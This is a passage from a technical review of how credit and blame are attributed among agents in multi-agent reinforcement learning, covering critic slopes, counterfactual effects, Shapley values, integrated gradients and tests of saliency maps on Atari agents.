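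The term wi(xi) doesn't depend on the agent's action, so it doesn't change the difference in utility between two of the agent's actions. However, the theorem assumes that the agents explore independently and that every joint action has positive probability. If the logs always have a2 = 1 + a1, a VDN critic can add c × a1 to agent 1's utility and subtract c(a2 − 1) from agent 2's. The total stays the same on the data, but both action slopes change. Writing the value as a sum doesn't remove the ambiguity in the two-agent example, whose cost is already a sum.

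Mixing weights are also ambiguous. *Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes VDN, QMIX and a related method in the form Qtot = k0 + Σ kiQi, where Qi is agent i's utility, and interprets ki as that agent's credit. *NA²Q* (2023) interprets such weights the same way. But doubling Qi and halving ki leaves Qtot unchanged, so the weights mean little unless something fixes the scale of the utilities. In VDN every weight is 1, even when one agent's action affects Qtot much more than another's. The slope of Qtot with respect to an agent's action doesn't depend on how the network divides the scale between ki and Qi, so it is the better quantity to compare, provided the data determine it.

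Separate rewards can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the log records 3a1 and a2² as two costs, and the investigator knows that each depends on only one agent's action. The data then determine both slopes, even when a2 = 1 + a1. If the log records only the total, the data can't separate the slopes. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) notes that engineers can always combine separate rewards into a team reward, but can't recover the separate rewards from the combined one.

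Assumptions about the reward's structure can also mislead. Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method in simulated teams where they could compute the correct credits. When the reward was a sum of individual terms, the error stayed nearly flat as the team grew, but it rose when the agents' actions interacted. They also tried a game that pays +1 if two agents choose numbers that are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. If one agent chooses at random, the other's number has no effect on the average reward, but it decides the outcome for any given choice by the first agent. A model with one term per agent explained 18% of the variation in new rewards. Adding terms for pairs of actions raised this to 64% and reduced the second agent's credit error from 1.742 to 0.643.

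Even with complete knowledge of Q, we would still have to choose a definition of credit, and additional data could not resolve a disagreement between definitions. Suppose either of two agents could prevent a collision alone, both act, and preventing it is worth 1. A difference reward compares the actual return with the return if one agent had not acted, so it gives each agent 0. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team, so it gives each agent 0.5. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the two can disagree, and that an exact Shapley value takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ evaluations for n agents, while a difference reward takes one.

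### Failures outside the support

The support is the region of states and joint actions that the critic's training data cover. A failure often lies outside it because a fault breaks the usual relation between the agents' actions. Suppose the logs have a2 ≈ 1 + a1, with independent noise of 0.1 on each action, and agent 2 then jams at a2 = 1.8 while a1 = 0. Each value could be common in the logs on its own, in which case checking each agent's range would not detect the failure. But a2 − 1 − a1 is 0.8, and its usual standard deviation is 0.14, so the combination is more than five standard deviations from normal.

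The true cost at these actions is 3.24, with slopes of 3 for agent 1 and 3.6 for agent 2. A critic with c = −1 predicts a cost of 2.44, with slopes of 4 and 2.6, so it ranks agent 1 first even though agent 2 has jammed. The episode's recorded cost could in principle expose the error, but the true and predicted costs differ by only 0.8, and a return noise of 5 would hide that difference in a single episode.

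The effect can grow as the failure continues. The other agents react to the fault, which takes the team into states it seldom or never visited in training, so the critic has to extrapolate in both states and actions. The attacks in Shefin and colleagues' experiments force such departures from the training data, and the traceback depends on the critic's gradients in the window just before the alarm, where those data are likely to be sparsest. MADDPG's critics may have been trained on some similar actions early on, when the policies were still poor. The HATRPO probe critic was fitted after training, so its data don't include those early actions.

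Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about explanations that remove part of the input in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that if a language model never encountered inputs with a given word missing, its output without that word reflects extrapolation and doesn't measure the word's effect. They therefore require the training data to include the kinds of change that an explanation relies on. For a critic, that would mean training on episodes with injected faults. Those episodes would need to vary which agent fails and what the others do at the time, because the agents' effects would be just as hard to separate if a fault always occurred alongside the same actions by teammates.

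## Does a slope show what would have happened had an agent acted differently?

A slope shows the effect of a very small change in an agent's action. Acting differently often means a large change, for which the slope can give the wrong size of effect, the wrong ranking of agents and even the wrong sign. These errors can occur even when the critic is perfect, so we assume from here on that its values and slopes match the true expected return everywhere.

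### Changes of ordinary size

In the two-agent example, the cost is 3a1 + a2², the agents chose a1 = 0 and a2 = 1, and the slopes are 3 and 2. The table shows how the cost changes when only one agent shifts its action. Agent 1's slope is constant, so it exactly predicts the effect of any shift by agent 1.

| Shift | Agent 1, actual change | Agent 2, change predicted by slope | Agent 2, actual change |
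|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.21 |
| +1 | +3 | +2 | +3 |
| +2 | +6 | +4 | +8 |
| −2 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| −3 | −9 | −6 | +3 |

The agents do equal harm at a shift of +1, but agent 2 does more at +2, which reverses the order of the slopes. A shift of −2 moves a2 from 1 to −1, which has the same square, so the cost stays at 1 although the slope predicts a fall of 4. No action by agent 2 could have lowered the cost by more than 1.

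Taylor's theorem limits the error of the first-order approximation:

|C(a + δ) − C(a) − g·δ| ≤ ½ M‖δ‖²

Here M is an upper limit on the size of the second derivative, in any direction, at every point on the straight path from a to a + δ. For agent 2, M = 2, so the error is at most δ², and here it equals δ². The bound also guarantees that two agents are ranked in the correct order if the gap between their predicted effects exceeds the sum of their error bounds. But the curvature at the recorded action isn't enough to calculate M, because the cost may bend more sharply further along the path. If the cost jumps, as it might at a collision, no finite M exists.

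Failures tend to change an agent's action by a large amount. A jammed motor may push at full power when the policy would have chosen no power, and the attacks in Shefin and colleagues' experiments replaced an agent's action entirely.

### When either agent alone is enough

Suppose two robots stand in a doorway that a third robot needs. Let ai be 1 if robot i blocks the doorway completely and 0 if it stays clear, and let the cost be

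C(a1, a2) = 1 − (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

At (1, 1) the cost is 1. Robot 1's slope is 1 − a2, which is zero, and robot 2's slope is also zero. Moving only one robot away leaves the cost at 1 because the other still blocks the doorway, but moving both reduces it to 0. Philosophers call it overdetermination when each of two causes would have been enough by itself.

Ranking by slope gives both robots a score of zero, as if neither had anything to do with the failure. Each robot's directional curvature D is also zero, because the only nonzero second derivative is the off-diagonal term, −1, which describes how the two actions interact. If the robots are at 0.9 and 0.8 instead, their slopes are 0.2 and 0.1, and robot 1 ranks first because robot 2 is slightly less in the way than robot 1.

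Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, describe the same situation with success in place of failure. Two language models answer a question, and a router selects the first model's answer 80% of the time. If both answers are correct, removing the first model doesn't change the team's chance of success. If only the first model's answer is correct, removing it lowers that chance by 0.8, although the model has done the same thing in both cases. The paper proves that if each agent has a fixed score, the scores can add up to the value of every possible group only if the agents never interact. In the doorway example, each robot would need a score of 1 because either robot alone causes a cost of 1, but the two together also cause a cost of 1, not 2.

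### Four different quantities

"How much an agent's action mattered" can refer to at least four quantities. Suppose a drone flew through the left side of a gap and crashed because a gust hit that side. On each flight, a gust is equally likely to hit the left or right side, and the drone crashes and receives a reward of −1 if it is on the side the gust hits.

| Quantity | Question | Answer for the drone |
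|---|---|---|
| Slope | How fast does the expected cost change as the drone shifts slightly? | 0 |
| Change in expected return | What would the average result be if the drone flew on the right this once and then followed its policy? | No change |
| Counterfactual effect | How would this flight have ended on the right, with the same gust? | The cost falls from 1 to 0 |
| Responsibility | Did the information available before the flight favour the right? | No |

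A critic's gradient estimates the slope, and the difference between two of the critic's outputs estimates the change in expected return. Neither gives the counterfactual effect in a particular crash, because the critic averages over the gusts that could have occurred, while that effect depends on the gust that did. Responsibility also depends on facts that don't change the counterfactual effect, such as whether the drone received a forecast of the gust and its policy ignored it.

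In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) define the total counterfactual effect of an action in a recorded episode as the expected outcome under an alternative action, given everything that happened in the episode, minus the actual outcome. To estimate it, they infer which random events are consistent with the record, draw samples of those events, and recompute the episode with that action changed. They used 100 samples for each effect.

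Data alone can't determine what would have happened had an agent acted differently. Suppose the drone's log contains only its position and whether it crashed. A motor that fails on half of all flights, whichever side the drone takes, would produce the same crash rates on each side as the gust mechanism. Flying on the right would certainly have prevented this crash if a gust caused it, but certainly not if the motor failed. Even a million test flights on each side couldn't distinguish the two mechanisms. This limit adds to those caused by agents acting together in the logs.

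Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add assumptions. They assume that the sources of randomness are independent of one another and satisfy noise monotonicity, which roughly means that the noise behind each variable can be ordered so that a higher value never gives a lower outcome, whatever the action. Any set of transition probabilities is compatible with this condition, so data can't refute it. For the drone, it implies that the noise that caused a crash on the left would also have caused one on the right, which is true of the motor but not of the gust. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that real systems often violate such assumptions, and suggest calculating bounds on the effect instead. For the drone, those bounds would run from 0% to 100%, but recording the gust would show whether the drone would also have crashed on the right.

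### Tracing an effect through the team

An early action mostly affects the outcome indirectly, through later states and through how the other agents respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these two routes. Let Y(x, z) be the expected outcome if the agent takes action x while all later actions are the ones that would have followed action z. If a is the actual action and b the alternative, then

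Y(b, b) − Y(a, a) = [Y(a, b) − Y(a, a)] + [Y(b, b) − Y(a, b)]

The first bracket is the effect that passes through the agents' later actions, and the second is what passes through the environment.

The main example is a simulated hospital patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. In one failed episode, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. Had the clinician given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. About 0.374 of this effect passes through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 through the patient's condition.

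The decomposition also shows how responsibility can differ from effect. A clinician can be expected to foresee how a drug affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will react afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest leaving out the AI's share of the effect, which would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame. That figure depends on a judgement about what the clinician should have known, which can't be calculated from the episode.

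The method divides the first bracket among agents by measuring the effect that passes through each possible group of agents and combining the results with Shapley values. Measuring each agent separately isn't enough, because across 8,728 alternative actions with large effects, the separate effects of the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

The method can give a coordinator a score of zero even when its instructions affect the outcome. In a second experiment, a language model acted as coordinator, telling two actors which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the coordinator responded by sending that actor to a different delivery point. The coordinator scored zero because it couldn't change the environment directly, and the actor that followed the new instruction received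 the whole score. By the same rule, a coordinator whose bad instructions turned a small deviation into a serious failure would also score zero.

### An agent's return and its stability

In Shefin and colleagues' traceback, the slopes describe how agent j's action affects agent i's expected return, but the alarm that starts the traceback concerns the instability of agent i's policy. They connect the two by saying that j's action affects i's value "and, by extension, its policy's stability signals".

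An agent's expected return and its policy can each change with little or no change in the other. If agent j takes a reward that agent i was heading for, out of i's sight, agent i's expected return drops but its observations and policy stay the same. If agent j instead steps into i's path and leaves two equally good detours, agent i's policy may go from near certainty to an even split while its expected return hardly changes. The slope of i's expected return along j's action would be large in the first case and small in the second, but someone looking for the source of instability in i's policy would need the reverse.

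Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence on how closely influence on policies follows influence on value. They process the agents' actions one at a time and compare how each action changes the certainty of the other agents' policies with how it changes the critic's value. They define certainty as the logarithm of the number of available actions minus the policy's entropy.

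The two measures agreed reasonably well in a foraging game, in which all the agents must surround the same apple before they can collect it. When one agent moved below an apple, its teammates became more certain what to do and every agent's value rose. The result was mixed in a predator-prey game. Approaching predators made the prey more certain what to do, presumably because it had to flee, but its value fell. In simulated football, the two measures didn't strictly match.

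This comparison relies on plots of normalised averages, and its measure of certainty isn't the Taylor remainder that Shefin and colleagues use. The value came from learned critics evaluated at states in which only some agents had moved, and such states may never have appeared in the critics' training. Even so, the prey's results show that an action can change an agent's certainty and its value in opposite directions, so a critic's slope can't be used to measure influence on a policy without a separate check.

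### Comparing an action with the agent's usual choice

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) replaces the slope with a finite comparison. In Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, the score of agent i is

Ai(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πi(a′i) Q(s, a with ai replaced by a′i)

where πi(a′i) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to the action a′i, and the sum runs over all of its actions. The score is the expected return of what the agent did minus the average over what it might have done, with the other agents' actions fixed. It needs no derivative, so it works for discrete choices without blending them. The network takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs Q for every action of agent i in one pass.

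COMA uses the agent's own policy as the standard of comparison, so it doesn't need the default action that difference rewards use to stand for not acting. Foerster and colleagues point out that the right default is often unclear. For a vehicle at high speed, stopping might count as doing nothing or as a drastic intervention.

Because COMA compares an action with the policy's average, it detects departures from the policy but largely misses bad policies. Suppose a policy gives "advance" a probability of 0.99 and "wait" 0.01, with expected returns of 10 and 2. If a fault forces the agent to wait, the average is 9.92 and the score is −7.92, which clearly identifies the fault. Now suppose the policy is badly trained and the returns are reversed. The agent advances, the average is 2.08 and the score is only −0.08, although waiting would have been better by 8. COMA also gives both robots in the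 doorway zero or nearly zero, since it changes only one action at a time. Foerster and colleagues designed the score for training, and their StarCraft experiments tested how well the trained teams played.

An investigator can also subtract a predicted baseline from the team's actual return. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse this case for teams of language models, with a critic that predicts the reward without seeing agent i's output. They prove that the score's average error is as large as the critic's error at the baseline. If the true baseline is 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.6, agent i's score is 0.1 too low on average. An agent with a true contribution of 0.3 would then score 0.2 on average and rank below an agent accurately scored at 0.25.

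The same error does no harm in training, because the baseline doesn't depend on agent i's output and so leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, however inaccurate it is. Good training results are therefore no evidence that these scores are right, and only weak evidence that slopes are.

The theorem doesn't cover a difference between two critic outputs, such as the COMA score. The critic's error for the alternative is subtracted from its error for the actual action, so the two errors may cancel or add up. A score that uses the actual return also has a weakness, because it includes the luck of that one episode.

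Estimates from logs also become noisy when the alternatives are rare. Ben-Gal and Tong trained three language models on school mathematics problems, with a router that picked one answer. One estimator of what would happen without a given agent divides by the router's probability of picking each answer. Early in training, its gradient noise was 1.9 times that of giving every agent the team's reward. After training, it was 15.4 times as high, by which time the router had become confident and seldom picked some agents. Using the exact contributions, calculated by grading every answer, produced less than half the noise of the shared reward both times.

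### Dividing the cost between agents

Shapley values and integrated gradients both divide the difference between an actual outcome and a reference outcome. Let v(S) be the cost when the agents in group S take their recorded actions and all others take reference actions. The Shapley value of agent i in a team of n is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include i. In the doorway, with staying clear as the reference, each robot scores 0.5, just like the two agents in the earlier example that could each have prevented a collision alone.

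Integrated gradients use slopes, but not only the slopes at the recorded actions. The method moves in a straight line from the reference a′ to the recorded a, averages each slope along the way, and multiplies by the displacement:

IGi = (ai − a′i) × average of ∂C/∂ai between a′ and a

In the doorway, robot 1's slope falls steadily from 1 to 0 along this line, so its average is 0.5. Averaging corrects the zero scores that the slopes gave, but it requires accurate slopes at joint actions the agents did not take, such as two robots half blocking a door.

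We can't tell from a score of 0.5 what would have happened if robot 1 had stayed clear. We can see this by comparing the doorway with a gate that breaks only if two robots push it together, where the penalty is a1 × a2.

| At a1 = a2 = 1 | Doorway: one robot is enough | Gate: both robots are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for each robot | 0 | 1 |
| Cost saved by changing one robot to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost saved by changing both | 1 | 1 |
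| Shapley value of each robot | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradient of each robot | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attributions are identical in both cases, but changing one robot's action would have saved the gate and achieved nothing at the doorway. The plain slopes happen to match these effects, because each cost is linear in either action when the other action is held fixed.

Integrated gradients give the exact effect of changing one agent's action if the reference differs from the recorded actions only for that agent. In the two-agent example, agent 2's slope averages zero between a2 = −1 and a2 = 1, which correctly shows that the change makes no difference. But the investigator could get the same answer by evaluating the critic at those two points and subtracting.

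### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the table is general. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which can be a single reference input or a whole dataset. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

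Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. The proof starts from completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. Take a function of one variable with a baseline of 0 and a recorded input of 1. The function f(x) = x has a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1. A second function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Its score is also 1. Increasing the input from 1 raises the first function and lowers the second, so the score can't be used to tell which way the output would change.

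Suppose then that a user sees only the attribution and wants to tell apart two behaviours, such as rising and falling, within a certain distance of the input. For any rule the user adopts, the worst-case probabilities of correctly recognising the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption. If the model is known to be linear, that assumption fails, and every method in question describes the model correctly.

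This is a worst-case result about models that could exist, so ordinary training might still produce networks for which the attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on classifiers and regression models, not critics, using five tabular and three image datasets with ten networks for each. They tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all, for changes of up to 10% of the input's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better than guessing in some tabular tests but not others, and on images every method was close to guessing.

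Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the doorway, the slopes add up to 0 while the cost difference is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues state that gradients can perfectly separate sensitive from insensitive inputs if the changes are small enough. As printed, this claim is too strong, because it uses one size of change for a whole class of models. For any distance we choose, a class as rich as the theorem assumes includes a function that is flat at the input but rises steeply within that distance. The claim holds if the allowed change can depend on the model, or if all the models share a limit on their curvature, as in the Taylor bound. Gradients therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion only for very small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues agree that they can fail for moderate ones.

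Their advice is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. They calculate how many queries this takes when the model's slope has a known limit L. To detect whether the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, n random queries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together, and the estimate for ten inputs is roughly 20,000.

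Investigating a failure often takes fewer evaluations of the critic, because the investigator has a specific alternative in mind, such as the action the policy would have chosen. Testing one alternative for each of ten agents, one agent at a time, takes 11 evaluations, including one for the recorded actions. Finding cases like the doorway requires changing several agents' actions at once. Testing all 45 pairs would add 45 evaluations, and testing every combination of the ten agents takes 1,024 in total.

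Direct queries are also less sensitive than slopes to small errors in the critic. The ripple described earlier changed a slope by 5, but it can change the difference between two values by at most 0.02. However, the critic must be accurate for the alternative action as well as the recorded one, and the logs may not show whether it is. With c = −2, the critic that fits the logs in which a2 always equals 1 + a1 predicts that shifting agent 1's action by +2 lowers the value by 10, and that the same shift for agent 2 lowers it by 4. The true reductions are 6 and 8.

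## What have tests on single trained agents found?

Tests on single agents, mostly trained to play Atari games, suggest that attribution maps help researchers form hypotheses about an agent but rarely establish on their own why it acted as it did. The strongest results come from studies that used a map to make a prediction, then tested the prediction by changing the game or the network.

A fidelity test checks whether an attribution describes the network correctly, and a truth test checks whether it describes the environment correctly. For the critic with the ripple, a score of 7 for agent 2 would pass a fidelity test but fail a truth test, because the true slope is 2. Most of the tests below measure fidelity, and several examine a policy rather than a critic. Those from before 2025 are now of historical interest, although newer studies build on their designs.

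### Explanations that nobody had tested

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed how researchers were using saliency maps, the heat maps that mark the most influential parts of an image. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used such maps to make a total of 46 claims about an agent. Forty of the claims proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Twenty-one of the 46 claims were based on gradient maps, and none of those 21 came with such evidence. Wang and colleagues' interpretation of their Enduro heat maps was among the untested claims.

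Some claims were too vague to test. One was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could refute that. Others led to a useful experiment. When maps suggested that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, researchers placed an extra pellet beside its usual route, and the agent did not eat it.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents trained with A2C, a method that learns a policy and a state-value function V in one network. They changed the state of the game instead of painting over pixels, so the game rendered each new image. They computed gradient maps and two kinds of perturbation map. Perturbation maps measure how the network's output changes when part of the image is blurred or hidden.

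The first hypothesis concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. The highlight became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

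The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it to zero every few steps, and followed the first 1,000 time steps. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, but the score was highlighted over time in nearly the same way as in the unaltered game. For gradient maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.26 and 0.29 for the three alterations with reported figures, so changes in saliency account for at most about 8% of the variation in reward changes. The published p-values match what we would get by treating the 1,000 time steps as independent. Successive moments of a game are not independent, so the correlations are more informative than the p-values.

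The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar are highlighted more when they come closer. In the recorded play, the correlations between distance and gradient saliency ranged from −0.06 to −0.15, so closer enemies were very slightly more salient. When the researchers moved the enemies, the table for gradient maps lists a slope, correlation and p-value of exactly 0 for every enemy. A p-value of 0 contradicts a correlation of 0, so the calculation may have failed. The perturbation maps also showed no consistent effect, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.13.

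Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an "exploratory" tool rather than an "explanatory" one. Their experiments support this conclusion about how people interpret the maps, but are weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the network. If a network has learned to respond to a tunnel only on one side of the screen, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the score, and altering the score did harm the agent's play, so the maps correctly identified the score as relevant. However, the amount of saliency did not track the amount of harm. The multi-agent paired test had a similar result, since its critical moments predicted instability better than they predicted lost reward.

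The study provides little evidence about critics in particular, because the network produces both a policy and a value, and the tables give a single correlation per method without separating the two.

### Randomising the weights

To be faithful, an attribution must at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from output to input, and computing a new attribution map after each layer. A map that barely changes is not a faithful account of what the network learned.

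Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which discards negative values whenever the gradient passes back through a ReLU unit. The result is no longer a derivative of the network's output. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

Multiplying the gradient by the input causes a related problem. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applied this product to a classifier trained on randomised data, and the shape of a handwritten 3 was still visible in the map. Pixels with a value of zero always get a score of zero, so the outline of the digit appears whatever the gradient is.

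*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applies this check to agents trained with DQN, a method that learns Q and picks the action with the highest value. The network is therefore a critic, which makes the study more relevant here than tests of policies. However, all five methods it tests perturb the image instead of using gradients. The study computed maps for 1,000 states in each of four games.

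Most of the methods passed, except the one from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which blurs a patch of the image and sums the squared changes in all the outputs. Randomising the output layer changed its maps relatively little, although that layer affects the choice of action most directly. When Huber and colleagues measured only the change in Q for the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the weights. They suggest that the sum over all actions reflects a general disturbance in the output layer instead of an effect on the decision.

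LIME, which divides the image into regions and scores each region as a whole, also seemed to fail on one of three similarity measures, but this was probably a false alarm. That measure compares edges, and LIME's maps always have sharp edges in the same places because the regions don't change.

A ranking can pass this check and still be wrong. If we randomised the weights of the critic with the ripple, its slopes of 3 and 7 would change completely, so its ranking would pass even though it puts the agents in the wrong order. Failing is more informative because it suggests that a ranking does not depend on what the critic has learned, so randomising the critic's weights would be another way to test the multi-agent traceback.

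### Uncovering the important pixels first

Huber and colleagues also measured fidelity more directly. They hid the whole image, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen), starting with the pixels a map ranked highest. At each step they recorded the network's output for the action it had originally chosen. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve of recorded outputs.

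They ran this test separately for Q and for the advantage. They hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise, and used randomly generated maps as a baseline. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time, RISE averages the results of many random masks, and SARFA measures changes specific to the chosen action.

| Output | Hidden with | Occlusion | RISE | SARFA | Random map |
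|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Black | 3.08 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Q | Noise | 0.54 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage | Black | 1.23 | 0.21 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Advantage | Noise | −0.52 | −0.01 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

With black, occlusion is clearly best for Q and SARFA is clearly best for the advantage, but with noise both are worse than a random map. Changing occlusion's own squares from black to grey raised its result for Q with noise to 2.98 but lowered its results with black to about the level of a random map. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all the methods at their original settings for the advantage with noise.

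The areas also vary widely between states. Occlusion's area of 3.08, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2. The researchers had tuned each method's settings on this measure, using ten states, which should have made the results better than an ordinary user would get.

Half-hidden screens fall outside the critic's training data, so the test partly measures how the critic extrapolates, which depends on whether the hidden pixels are replaced with black or noise. A map can therefore rank pixels well for one kind of change and badly for another. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide which kind of change matters for their purpose before choosing a method.

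The difference between Q and the advantage is easier to interpret. None of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected highlighted the displayed score, while maps from all the other methods regularly did. The score helps to predict the return but usually doesn't help to choose an action. Explaining why a critic predicts failure may therefore require a different map from explaining why the agent turned left.

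### Finding errors and editing networks

Software errors are another outside standard, because a developer can confirm them in the code. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared gradient methods on Breakout and Seaquest. Some of their networks had separate branches for V and the advantage, following Wang and colleagues, and others were trained with A3C, which learns a policy alongside V.

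One of the developers' Seaquest networks had errors but still scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a similar network without them, so the problem could not be detected from its score. Maps made with guided backpropagation showed strong but disordered gradients in the value branch. The developers checked that branch and found two mistakes: an incorrectly connected layer and a fault in how the two branches were merged. In another network, the maps showed that only the first three layers were learning, and replacing the layers above them fixed the problem.

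These successes, the first of which involved the value branch of a critic, show that a map can reveal a broken network, but that is easier than ranking the inputs of a working one. Rosynski and colleagues found that plain gradients, the closest equivalent to the action gradients used to rank agents, were very poorly suited to debugging because they were so noisy.

They also argue that Adebayo and colleagues' criticism of guided backpropagation doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the maps highlight relevant objects and change as an agent learns. The experiments they list vary the method, the agent, the layer and the amount of training, but don't include randomised weights. An edge detector would also highlight a submarine and fish on a plain background, so looking at the maps can't show whether the criticism applies.

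Rosynski and colleagues also used maps to predict behaviour. One Seaquest agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot at whatever appeared beside it, and its gradients were strong on fish at that depth and weak on the others. They infer that it would cope badly if the fish arrived differently, but they didn't report changing the game to test this. They also found no sign that Grad-CAM, which is meant to show which parts of the input favour a particular output, highlighted the objects that determined the chosen action.

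The best evidence for attribution from a value function comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020). The researchers studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game with obstacles and enemies, and used attribution to find which features inside the network influenced its value function and policy. They then edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to particular hazards, and checked which hazards caused the edited agents to fail. This is a stronger test than inspecting an attribution map, because the edits should cause specific failures that would not otherwise be expected. The results show that the researchers correctly identified features the agent used, but not that the sizes of the attributions rank those features correctly or that the value function's estimates are accurate.

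### Which moment mattered most?

A ranking of time steps can be compared directly with the outcome, because a researcher can change the action at one step and measure the effect on the reward. StateMask (2023) builds its ranking from such changes. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) describes how StateMask replaces an agent's actions with random ones and treats a state as critical if this changes the reward substantially. If random steering at step 10 leaves a car's return at 50, but random steering at step 30 lowers it to 20, step 30 ranks higher.

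Testing every step separately would take many runs, so the method trains a second network, called a mask, to determine when to randomise the agent's actions. In Maliha and Hougen's version for teams, each agent has its own mask, which outputs a number m between 0 and 1 for the current state. The agent follows its policy if m is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. Training aims to keep the return as close as possible to the original, so a successful mask randomises actions where the choice hardly matters and keeps the policy's actions at the critical moments.

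MAGIC-MASK's details, as printed, don't fully match this aim. Its main loss for the mask is the squared difference between the average of m and 0.5. A mask that outputs 0.5 in every state would minimise that loss without ranking any states. The ranking therefore depends on the extra terms for reward and policy similarity, which appear in the algorithm without a formula. The algorithm also labels the randomised states as critical, although the objective should make those the unimportant ones.

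EDGE (2021) instead fits a model that predicts the final reward from the recorded episode, then ranks the steps by how much they contribute to the prediction. This doesn't require changing any actions, but a step that predicts a failure without causing it, such as a warning light coming on before every crash, would also rank highly.

StateMask's standard is closer to what a failure investigator wants, because the change in reward comes from the environment rather than a critic's prediction. But it measures the effect of acting at random, which can differ greatly from the effect of acting well. Suppose three of four actions lead to a crash and the policy picks one of them. A random action would prevent the crash only a quarter of the time, so the step may seem fairly unimportant, even though the fourth action would always have prevented it.

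Neither ranking comes from a critic's gradients, so if these methods succeeded, they would show that researchers can identify important moments, but not that the moments with the steepest critic gradients are the important ones. Testing that would require ranking the same steps by gradient and comparing both rankings with the measured changes in reward.

### Predicting which agents will break

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses several of the weaknesses that Atrey and colleagues identified. Beylier, Selder and colleagues add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average it over a fixed set of 50 images. Repeating this during training shows how an agent's reliance on each object develops. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards through the layers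 and divides it among the units of each layer according to their contributions. They repeat the main comparisons with plain gradients, smoothed gradients and perturbation.

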